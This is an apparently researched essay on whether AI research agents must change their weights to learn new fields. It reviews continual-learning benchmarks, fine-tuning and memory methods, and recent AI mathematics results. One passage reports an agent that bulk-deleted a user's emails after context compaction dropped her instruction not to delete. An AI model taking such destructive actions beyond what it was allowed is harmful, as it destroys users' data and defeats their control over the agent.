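Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. That text should contain nothing about digital computers. They tested the model on Python exercises, with a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples in each prompt, and counted an exercise as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. They ran the same test on pairs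 of models at smaller and larger sizes, with one in each pair trained on old text and the other on the modern web.

The models trained on old text did far worse than their web-trained counterparts, which had seen Python code in training. All the old-text models' correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or slight changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might also be luck, since a model that mostly copies the example and sometimes changes a symbol could produce the same answer in 100 attempts.

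Results did improve slowly but steadily as the models grew, so the poor scores may mean that programming is too different from anything in the old text to be learned from a few examples, or that the models were too weak. Their training text was poor because software had to read it from scanned pages. In controlled tests, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from human transcriptions of the same pages, or about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning.

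Talkie is also unreliable about its own time. When asked to describe 2026, it predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. If a model is this weak on facts that were in print, its failure to learn programming from a few examples is only slight evidence about what a stronger model could do.

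Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on texts from 1800 to 1875 and asked it about modern concepts. The model explained them by analogy with things in its training texts, and described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". It wrote fluently about a computer without any of the knowledge needed to build or use one. A research agent could likewise produce a plausible description of an unfamiliar method and mistake that for the ability to carry it out.

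### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Inventing a method is a harder test than learning one from examples. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would count success as artificial general intelligence. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with inventions that came after talkie's training cutoff, including the helicopter patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 account of a computing machine.

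If a model limited to text from before 1911 failed to discover relativity, nobody could tell whether the obstacle was the missing theory or the model's limited general ability. Not much old text survives in usable form, which limits how capable such a model could be. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens for a model with 7.24 billion weights. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A model limited to text from before 1911 would probably be weaker than that.

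Success could be misleading too, since later text easily gets into the training data. Old books get new introductions, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Talkie had learned some details about the United Nations, which was founded 15 years after its cutoff. A single misdated textbook could teach a model relativity. The model page *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the project's standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and describes a separate version trained only on earlier text. To measure such leaks, Luo and colleagues used 2,344 historical events to build a test of both a model's knowledge of the past and whether its answers include information from after its cutoff.

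Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models would fail Hassabis's test for a deeper reason. In his account, the test requires abduction, which invents an explanation, whereas deduction derives conclusions from assumptions and induction finds patterns in data. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports his argument that AI models learn from the gap between a prediction and the result, and that Newton's theory had almost no such gap. Its one known failure was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had tried to explain this with an unseen planet, and Zahavy expects that an AI system would have done the same. In his view, Einstein found his starting point by imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

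The argument leaves out a contradiction between two existing theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. A system could find that contradiction by comparing two texts, without new data or a body. Finding it would not have been enough to produce the new theory, but it would have given the system a reason to look for one. Zahavy's paper is also a position paper, which argues from history and does not test whether models can invent explanations.

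Einstein's work included learning an existing method. In 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help, and Grossmann taught him the geometry of curved spaces. Mathematicians had developed this geometry during the nineteenth century and turned it into a practical method of calculation by about 1900, so it was already in libraries by 1911. Einstein still had to recognise that it suited his problem and then spend years learning to use it.

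### Methods as text and as programs

These histories also give a reason not to treat skills as a separate obstacle. Ulam combined sampling with a computer, and Einstein combined a physical idea with an existing branch of geometry. If most new methods recombine old ones, a model that already has the components may need only a short description, or may find the combination itself. A description of the basic Monte Carlo method fits on a page because the reader can already add, divide and draw random numbers.

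A method can also be saved as a program. A Monte Carlo average takes about ten lines of code. An agent would make mistakes if it worked through 10,000 random draws in its own text, but it can run them as code in a fraction of a second. The program follows the same steps every time, and other agents can copy it. By contrast, each laboratory that Collins studied had to learn to build the laser for itself.

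Using a program well requires knowing when it is appropriate as well as how to run it. Suppose a machine fails once in a million operations, and an agent estimates the failure rate from 10,000 simulated operations. The chance that the simulation contains no failures is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. The program then returns a failure rate of zero and, because every result was the same, an estimated error of zero. An agent that only knows how to run the program would report zero as the exact failure rate.

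Importance sampling is a better method, and its description also fits on a page. The agent makes failures artificially common in the simulation and gives each one a correspondingly smaller weight, so the average is still correct. Someone could add a warning about rare events to the program's instructions. Much of an expert's judgement can be written down as such warnings, but a new project is likely to involve cases that none of them covers. How far an agent can handle those cases by reading more, and whether it would need further training, are separate questions.

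The case for text and programs is strongest in mathematics. Georgescu and Narayanamurti attribute AI's many recent successes there partly to mathematicians formalising and documenting their work more thoroughly than most scientists. Another likely reason is that computers can check many mathematical answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error without waiting for an experiment. Feedback is slower at a laboratory bench. The primate researcher whom Hou and colleagues interviewed often waited a week for his supervisor to look at a device he had built, and by then he had forgotten how he made it.

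## Is reading new material enough, or must the weights change?

On a strong reading, Gillen and Barnett's claim means that the weights have to change. Researchers debate this under the name of continual learning, but they often argue about different things, because some use the term for a system that keeps track of recent events and others for one that becomes an expert in a field it did not know.

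### A textbook from an unknown science

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for weight changes with a thought experiment. Suppose a field of science is wildly different from everything in a model's training data, and someone puts a huge textbook on it into the model's context window. Byrnes is sure that the model could not understand the field, criticise it and build on it. He thinks a model can use a web of new concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are in its weights, which happens when the training data use them correctly many times. His argument rests on his judgement of how language models work rather than on an experiment.

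The design of language models partly supports the judgement. A model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer it can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, which is how a definition on page 3 can affect its reading of page 300. If every chapter defines its terms using the previous chapter's, a term in chapter 20 depends on a chain of 20 steps, and the model has to work through that chain in the same layers it uses for everything else. Further training could store the finished concept in the weights, so that using it takes fewer steps. But a model can also write down an intermediate conclusion and read it back, which sends the conclusion through all the layers again. The fixed number of layers may therefore make new material with long chains of definitions slow to use, but not unusable.

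Byrnes also argues that a model with frozen weights can't practically imitate learning over long periods. He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps. Developers train a language-style model on a record of this process, freeze its weights and ask it to continue as the program would. The frozen model would have to reproduce the results of the program's repeated weight changes, and Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get those results is to run the steps. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few of them. He estimates that future language models might match what a data centre full of human geniuses could do in a minute, but not the new sciences those geniuses would invent if sealed inside it for a century.

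When readers objected that current models also go through reinforcement learning, Byrnes conceded that he had conflated several claims. He then made the broader claim that no kind of training can teach a model to keep learning over the long run with frozen weights. He does not conclude that language models can never lead to superintelligence. A program that gathered data and retrained the model in a loop would count as learning in his sense, but he doubts that language models on their own could add useful new concepts to their weights this way.

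The argument about imitation is not enough to support Byrnes's conclusion about science. A research system could reach good results using notes, calculations and programs, without reproducing the learning process of a game-playing program or a brain. The textbook case is harder to answer, because any system that works with frozen weights must at some point read about new concepts and use them.

### Hunches that nobody writes down

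In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) raises a different worry, that notes lose implicit knowledge, which is similar to the tacit knowledge of laboratory workers. Lee gave ChatGPT five paragraphs of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012, and it could not confidently identify the author. It named him after four more paragraphs but could not point to any phrase or habit that gave him away. The model had learned his style in training without being able to describe it.

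People form such hunches all the time, and Lee thinks original ideas often start as hunches. A model with frozen weights forms far fewer, in his view, and loses them when a session ends, because its files hold only what it can put into words or code. He compares an agent that relies on notes to an office that hires a different temporary worker every week, each of whom starts by reading the careful notes the last one left. This might be fine for a receptionist, but as an intern at Google in 2010, Lee needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database. He grants that a model reads far faster than a person and can go through hundreds of cycles of reading and acting in the time a person takes for one.

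But an agent can save more than its own descriptions. To help a later session recognise an author, it could keep 50 pages of that author's work for the session to read. It could also train a small separate network to recognise the style and save that network as a file. This changes some weights, but not those of the model that runs the agent. Lee's objection is strongest when a hunch draws on more experience than fits in a context window and the agent cannot tell which part of that experience produced the hunch.

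The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought wider attention to the lack of continual learning in June 2025. According to Transformer, he called it a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him several months later.

### The case for long contexts and good notes

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the opposite view in August 2025, saying that continual learning may be a problem "that is not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts a special solution is necessary, because he expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners anyway.

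The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how a system could learn on the job without any change to its weights. It notes that Amodei has also discussed this idea in an interview with Patel. After finishing a task, which may have filled much of its context window, the model writes two kinds of text. Short "memories", such as a company's preference for messages in German, stay in the context window for every later task. The model also saves detailed documentation of what it did and learned in files, which it opens when it needs them.

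The essay estimates how long a model could keep adding memories to its context window. If the window holds a million tokens and a task needs 500,000, the other 500,000 can hold memories. A model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each would fill that space in 50 days. If it added only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could inherit the memories, condense them and carry on.

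According to the essay, this doesn't work very well yet because good notes are hard to write. A model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know and how that copy will understand a short reminder. The essay sketches an untested way to train this skill directly. Developers would have one copy of a model finish a task and write notes, give those notes to new copies facing similar and different tasks, and reward the first copy for how well the new copies do, minus a penalty for longer notes.

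Writing the essay changed the essayist's mind about whether continual learning is a serious obstacle to AI progress in the near future. But the proposal still relies on some weight changes. The essayist expects gains in intelligence, as opposed to information, to come from each new generation of models, which the developer trains. For a project that lasts several years, the disagreement with Byrnes is therefore partly about whether the weights have to change as the model works or only every few months.

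Notes can also fail to preserve explicit instructions, not just hunches. When a session outgrows the context window, the agent's software deletes or summarises the oldest part, a process developers call compaction. Lee describes a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any. Compaction dropped the second half of the instruction, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk.

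### CL-bench and new material in the context window

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, tested how well models use material they have only just read. Their benchmark, CL-bench, has 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts. Experts invented some of the texts, altered real documents for others, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. One text might set out the laws of a fictional country, and another might contain the results of an experiment. Each text contains everything a model needs to solve the tasks based on it. A model that was not given the texts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

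In one task, the text is a manual for software that controls a fleet of delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual requires and didn't fill in which drone should fly where.

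Ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 came first with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The models did worst, averaging 11.8%, on tasks that required them to infer a rule from data or work inside a simulated environment. Newer versions were not always better, since GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, less than GPT-5.1. All ten models date from 2025, so these scores do not describe the newest ones.

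The scores would be higher under more lenient marking. Epoch AI explains that a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all its criteria, and the average task has about 17. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would solve 0.92¹⁷, or about 24%, of such tasks. The criteria are probably not independent, since one misunderstanding can make an answer fail several criteria at once, so the true rate per criterion may be lower than 92%. Some failures also had little to do with new knowledge. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers violated a formatting instruction, often along with other errors.

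CL-bench tests a milder kind of novelty than Byrnes has in mind. Its average input is 10,400 tokens long, or about 25 pages of a book. A fictional legal system still has courts, precedents and penalties, which the model knows from real ones. Models that do poorly with this much new material would probably do worse with a whole new science, so the low scores fit Byrnes's prediction. But Dou and colleagues did not train any model on the same texts, so the scores don't show whether his remedy of changing the weights would help.

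### Learning from experience over many tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve as they work through a series of related problems. It is separate from the similarly named CL-bench and comes from a different group, mainly at Berkeley and the company Snorkel AI. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can send the database up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that remembers what it learned should need fewer queries as it goes, until a reorganisation of the database halfway through makes some of its knowledge out of date.

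A strong model can do well at such tasks without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If an agent scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

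The simplest way to give a model experience is to keep the full history of earlier problems in its context window. Asawa and colleagues compared this with a notepad the model keeps and with several ready-made memory systems. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. The commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex compress long histories.

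| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with notepad | Gain with other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. This is true of the best result and most of the others, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

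Lee would expect the notepad results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because a model loses something when it reduces its experience to notes. The missing part could be implicit knowledge or ordinary facts that the model failed to write down. Asawa and colleagues observed agents that stuck to early mistakes even after feedback had exposed them, and better notes could fix that.

Keeping the full history is possible here because each series has only tens of problems. Over months of research, the history would outgrow any current context window, leaving a choice between notes and training. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the weights. Their tasks are also further from Byrnes's textbook than CL-bench is, because the agent has to discover how one database or one opponent behaves, using concepts it already has.

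### Reading compared with fine-tuning

Training a model on a text does not necessarily teach it more than having it read the text. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts both ways. Facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" used nonsense words so that the model could not already know them. The researchers then tested whether the model could infer what the facts implied but did not state, for example that glon are less dangerous than femp.

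Lampinen and colleagues found that a model generally used new material better when it read the material in its context window than when it was fine-tuned on it. They tested the model on the invented celebrities that Berglund and colleagues had used to demonstrate the reversal curse. It answered reversed questions nearly perfectly with the whole data set in context, and nearly always wrongly after fine-tuning. It also drew two-step conclusions better from text it had read. In a preliminary test with an invented procedure, a set of calculus-like rules for transforming expressions, reading again worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples.

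The researchers then combined the two methods by having a model read the training documents in context and write rewordings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. This narrowed the gap between fine-tuning and reading in context, and in many cases fine-tuning did better. A fair test of whether weight changes help should therefore include this step, because fine-tuning on the original text alone puts the trained model at a disadvantage.

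Lampinen and colleagues built the experiment's most elaborate data set, which has 110 categories of animals and objects with their properties, by taking its structure from the real world and replacing the words with made-up ones. A model that reads that "gruds" are a kind of "abme" is learning new names for a relation like the one between dogs and mammals. In the kind of science Byrnes imagines, the relations would be new as well.

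### Why training on new material damages old knowledge

Forgetting is the main practical obstacle to changing a model's weights while it works. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to answer 2 to the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It now has to learn to answer 3 to the input (1, 0). Because x₂ is zero in the new example, training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 3 + 1 = 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but training on the new example alone never reaches them because it leaves w₂ at 1.

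If developers mix old examples with the new ones, training can find weights that suit both. Transformer reports that AI companies mix examples this way. But the set of old examples grows with everything the model learns.

Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. Its adapter is the product of two thin tables of numbers, one with 8 columns and one with 8 rows, which together hold only 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. An adapter takes little compute to train and is easy to remove. But it has little room for new knowledge, and it can still change the model's old answers because it affects every input that passes through the layer.

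Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, confined the changes to weights that other knowledge rarely uses. They replaced one part of a model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model consults only a small number for each token. When new text arrives, the method finds the slots that this text uses much more than ordinary text does, and trains only those. To rank a slot, it multiplies the slot's share of all look-ups for the new text by

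log((B + 1)/(b + 1)),

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. With a sample of 1,000 batches, a slot that accounts for 1% of the look-ups but occurs in every batch scores zero, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0. It probably helps with grammar or something equally general, so the method leaves it alone. A slot with 0.4% of the look-ups that occurs in only nine batches scores 0.004 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.018.

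Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on other questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with the sparse method, which taught the new facts at least as well. Their model had the memory built in from pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memories to existing models and also reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning badly damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. Both papers mainly measure whether a model can take in facts without losing old abilities. They remove forgetting as an objection to changing the weights, but do not show that a model understands a new field better when knowledge of it is stored in the weights.

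### From a document to an adapter in under a second

Fine-tuning is also slow, which matters for an agent that reads many documents a day. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network that takes in a document and produces a LoRA adapter for a language model in one step. With the adapter, the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the context window.

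Training compares two copies of the same model. One answers questions with the document in its context, and the other answers them with only the adapter. The network that writes the adapter is adjusted until the second copy's answers resemble the first's. Developers could already train a model to match such answers for one document at a time, but they had to generate questions and train again for each one. Charakorn and colleagues trained their network on millions of texts so that it could handle a new one without further training.

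On a standard test of reading comprehension, a model with 2 billion weights and such an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the text in view. Producing the adapter took less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for the older method. Although the model can read only about 8,000 tokens at once, with an adapter it almost always recalled a four-digit number hidden in a text of up to 40,000 tokens.

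This method turns what a model reads into lasting changes to its weights, which in-context learning does not do. It is less promising for learning a new science from a textbook, because it trains the adapter to imitate a model that has the document in context. If that model cannot understand the science with the textbook in view, the adapter is trained on poor answers. The adapter saves memory and time, but it lost some accuracy on the comprehension test.

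### Training on the problem itself

A research system may not need to remember anything beyond the problem it is working on. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single unsolved problem, and it found a better solution than anyone had before. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b. The model writes 512 candidate solutions, and a program scores each one. Training then adjusts the weights, through a LoRA adapter, to make the best candidates more likely, and the model writes another 512. After 50 rounds, or 25,600 candidates, the process keeps the best solution. A run costs about $500.

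Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, which would reward a model for making safe attempts. A discovery needs only one excellent attempt, so the method weights each candidate in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly the method favors high scores. With β = 10, a candidate that scores 0.8 gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of one that scores 0.5. The method also starts many new attempts from promising earlier ones, while still returning to those it has explored less.

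| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Run time of a program on an A100 chip, in microseconds | 4,531 | none | 2,198 |
| Run time on the newer H100 chip, in microseconds | 1,371 | none | 1,161 |
| Score in a programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
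| Removing noise from data on single cells (higher is better) | 0.64 | none | 0.71 |

The improvements range from about 0.01%, in the mathematical problem and the programming contest, to a halving of the run time on the older chip. Some of the improvement may come from the search rather than the training, since a model with frozen weights could also build on its best earlier attempts. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposes training only a small model that suggests strategies, while a much larger model that writes the solutions stays unchanged. If this works as well, only a small share of a system's weights has to change.

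TTT-Discover is the closest of these methods to Byrnes's idea of learning, because the model changes through its own trials and needs no expert to copy. But it depends on a program that can score every attempt on a continuous scale. Such a program can score faster code immediately, but it could not have scored Bernstein's theory of the nerve impulse before someone put an electrode into a squid axon. The method also learns for only one problem, while a century of science would require each discovery to help with the next.

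### No single method wins

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a small model, Qwen3-8B, using the same tests. Two rewrite the model's instructions or keep a playbook of lessons. The others train its weights or compress what it has read.

In one test, a model learned three unrelated subjects in a row: using software tools, answering finance questions, and biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, improved the finance results by almost 40%, but they fell nearly to their starting level after the biology stage. Only one method ended with all three scores at or above their starting level. It trains the weights with an earlier version of the model as its teacher, which keeps the model close to what it already knew.

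The same caution was a handicap when facts changed. The researchers gave the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, then tested it on those and on unchanged facts. With GEPA, the model learned the changed facts best but lost some of the unchanged ones. The method that had done best with the three subjects did worse here, and the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the model's knowledge of the changed facts without this loss, but it failed in another test on predicting share prices, where the feedback was noisy.

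The study also had agents carry out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, a playbook raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised a model with 8 billion weights from zero to 40%. However, the smaller model learned from a stronger agent's successful runs, not from its own experience.

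The paper concludes that in most of these settings rewriting the prompt is not enough and the model needs actual learning. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence for the strong reading, because the same model fell short with written lessons and did better with further training. But the result comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the paper warns that larger models may behave differently. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts such a difference, with models using notes better as they become more capable.

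### Testing the textbook case directly

None of these experiments gives a model a whole new science to learn. Language models trained only on old text could be used for such an experiment. Talkie, for example, was trained on almost nothing written after 1930, so a modern textbook on programming or molecular biology would be full of concepts missing from its weights. In its Python test, talkie was given a few sample functions but no textbook.

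Researchers could give one copy of such a model the complete book, with room to reason and take notes. They could train a second copy on the book plus rewordings and worked conclusions like those Lampinen and colleagues added. They would then test both copies on problems whose answers are not in the book but follow from its ideas. Byrnes predicts that the first copy would fail. If it did and the trained copy succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the weights have to change. If both failed, the model might simply be too weak, which is likely with talkie. The test therefore has to wait for a much more capable model that knows equally little about the modern world.

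## What have AI systems had to learn in the research they have done so far?

Nobody has yet given a capable model the textbook of an unknown science, but AI systems have taken part in a good deal of real research. For each case, we can ask what the model learned in training, what people gave it, what it measured or computed as it worked, and what it kept afterwards. The cases that most challenge Gillen and Barnett's argument are those in which somebody reached a new result just by combining published work.

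### Combining published work

People with Raynaud's disease lose circulation in their fingers when they are cold. By the 1980s, medical papers had reported that these patients' blood tends to be unusually thick and that its platelets clump together too easily. Other papers, on diet, had reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups rarely cited each other. The information scientist Don Swanson read both, and suggested in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. He did this without AI, but a model trained on the same papers would have had every premise of his argument.

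The hypothesis came from reading, but confirming it required an experiment. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) tested it in a controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil improved cold tolerance in patients whose Raynaud's had no known cause, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. A system that works as Swanson did also has to pick out the promising links from all the possible ones. A library that covers 1,000 topics contains 499,500 pairs, and few would be worth a trial.

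A mathematical result needs a proof, not a trial. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes a false claim from October 2025, when an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful but added no new mathematics.

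Later results were new. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from the model Astra, each of which solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. One concerns groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that interact in an organised way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular manner, and Astra proved that at least one group cannot be approximated this way. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, specialists found that the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

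Those two papers were probably in Astra's training data. If so, the model needed no facts from outside that data to prove the theorem and only had to work out how the ideas fit together. This is good evidence that publishable mathematics does not always require a system to learn, even on the weak reading of "must learn".

OpenAI also failed to give proper credit for some of the older ideas. Another of the ten results, about how densely balls can fill a space with 1,000 or more dimensions, relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator. Miller accused the company of misconduct. A model can easily learn an argument in training without learning who made it. If that happened here, the model lacked a fact about the literature that a search could have supplied.

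### Epoch AI's test on open problems

Companies mostly announce their successes, so readers cannot tell from their announcements how often a model fails or how much help it had. To find out, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 problems under the same conditions (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Bloom chose the problems that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open on his site. For each one, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

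The models had whatever mathematics they had learned in training. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave them the exact statement of each conjecture in Lean, a library of standard results, algebra software, a note-taking tool and the text of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The models had no internet connection or human guidance, and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each problem. In August 2026, nobody knew how to settle any of the 68 conjectures, so the answers could not have been in the training data.

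A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. One took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that, with a 3% success rate and a budget of $300 per attempt, each solution would cost roughly $10,000.

The researchers also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. These attempts and the main run with Astra cost over $220,000. They tried 56 of the 63 remaining problems at least twice, without success.

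One of the three extra problems dates from 1931. Take *n* different positive whole numbers, none larger than *N*, and suppose that no two selections from them have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and the largest is half of 2⁴. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that *N* can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however many numbers there are. The best construction mathematicians had found brought *N* down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set of numbers goes below it.

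Astra probably did not recall these solutions from an obscure source. It solved one problem, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions contain three distinct arguments. A model repeating one obscure paper would be more likely to give the same argument each time.

It is less clear how much the supplied papers helped. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in OEIS Open, a similar test on conjectures about number sequences, neither a collection of papers nor more elaborate agent software improved accuracy over a basic agent. The models may already have had the relevant ideas in their weights, or they may have been poor at using what they could look up. Adamczewski and Bloom still provided both the papers and the software, in case later models could use them better.

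A problem may go unsolved even when a model has found a correct argument, because the model can run out of money while writing the argument in Lean, particularly if it uses a known theorem that is missing from Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite. In such a case, the model has to acquire a formal version of a theorem that mathematicians already know.

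Within two months, by 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. A single OpenAI release accounted for many of them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that this much computation costs between $100 and $1,000. They report that OpenAI claims to have completely solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claims at least some progress on around 9% of those attempted.

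Most of these results lack a complete computer check. Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that 42% came with a full Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave about the same figure at the end of November. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or repairable, but also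 expects some serious errors among the unchecked ones.

The sign error probably did not come from missing knowledge, since a model that can write research mathematics can handle signs. A check would have caught it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. People made that decision, so any poor judgement was at least partly theirs.

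Outsiders know little about what else people contributed. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suggest that the model proposed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

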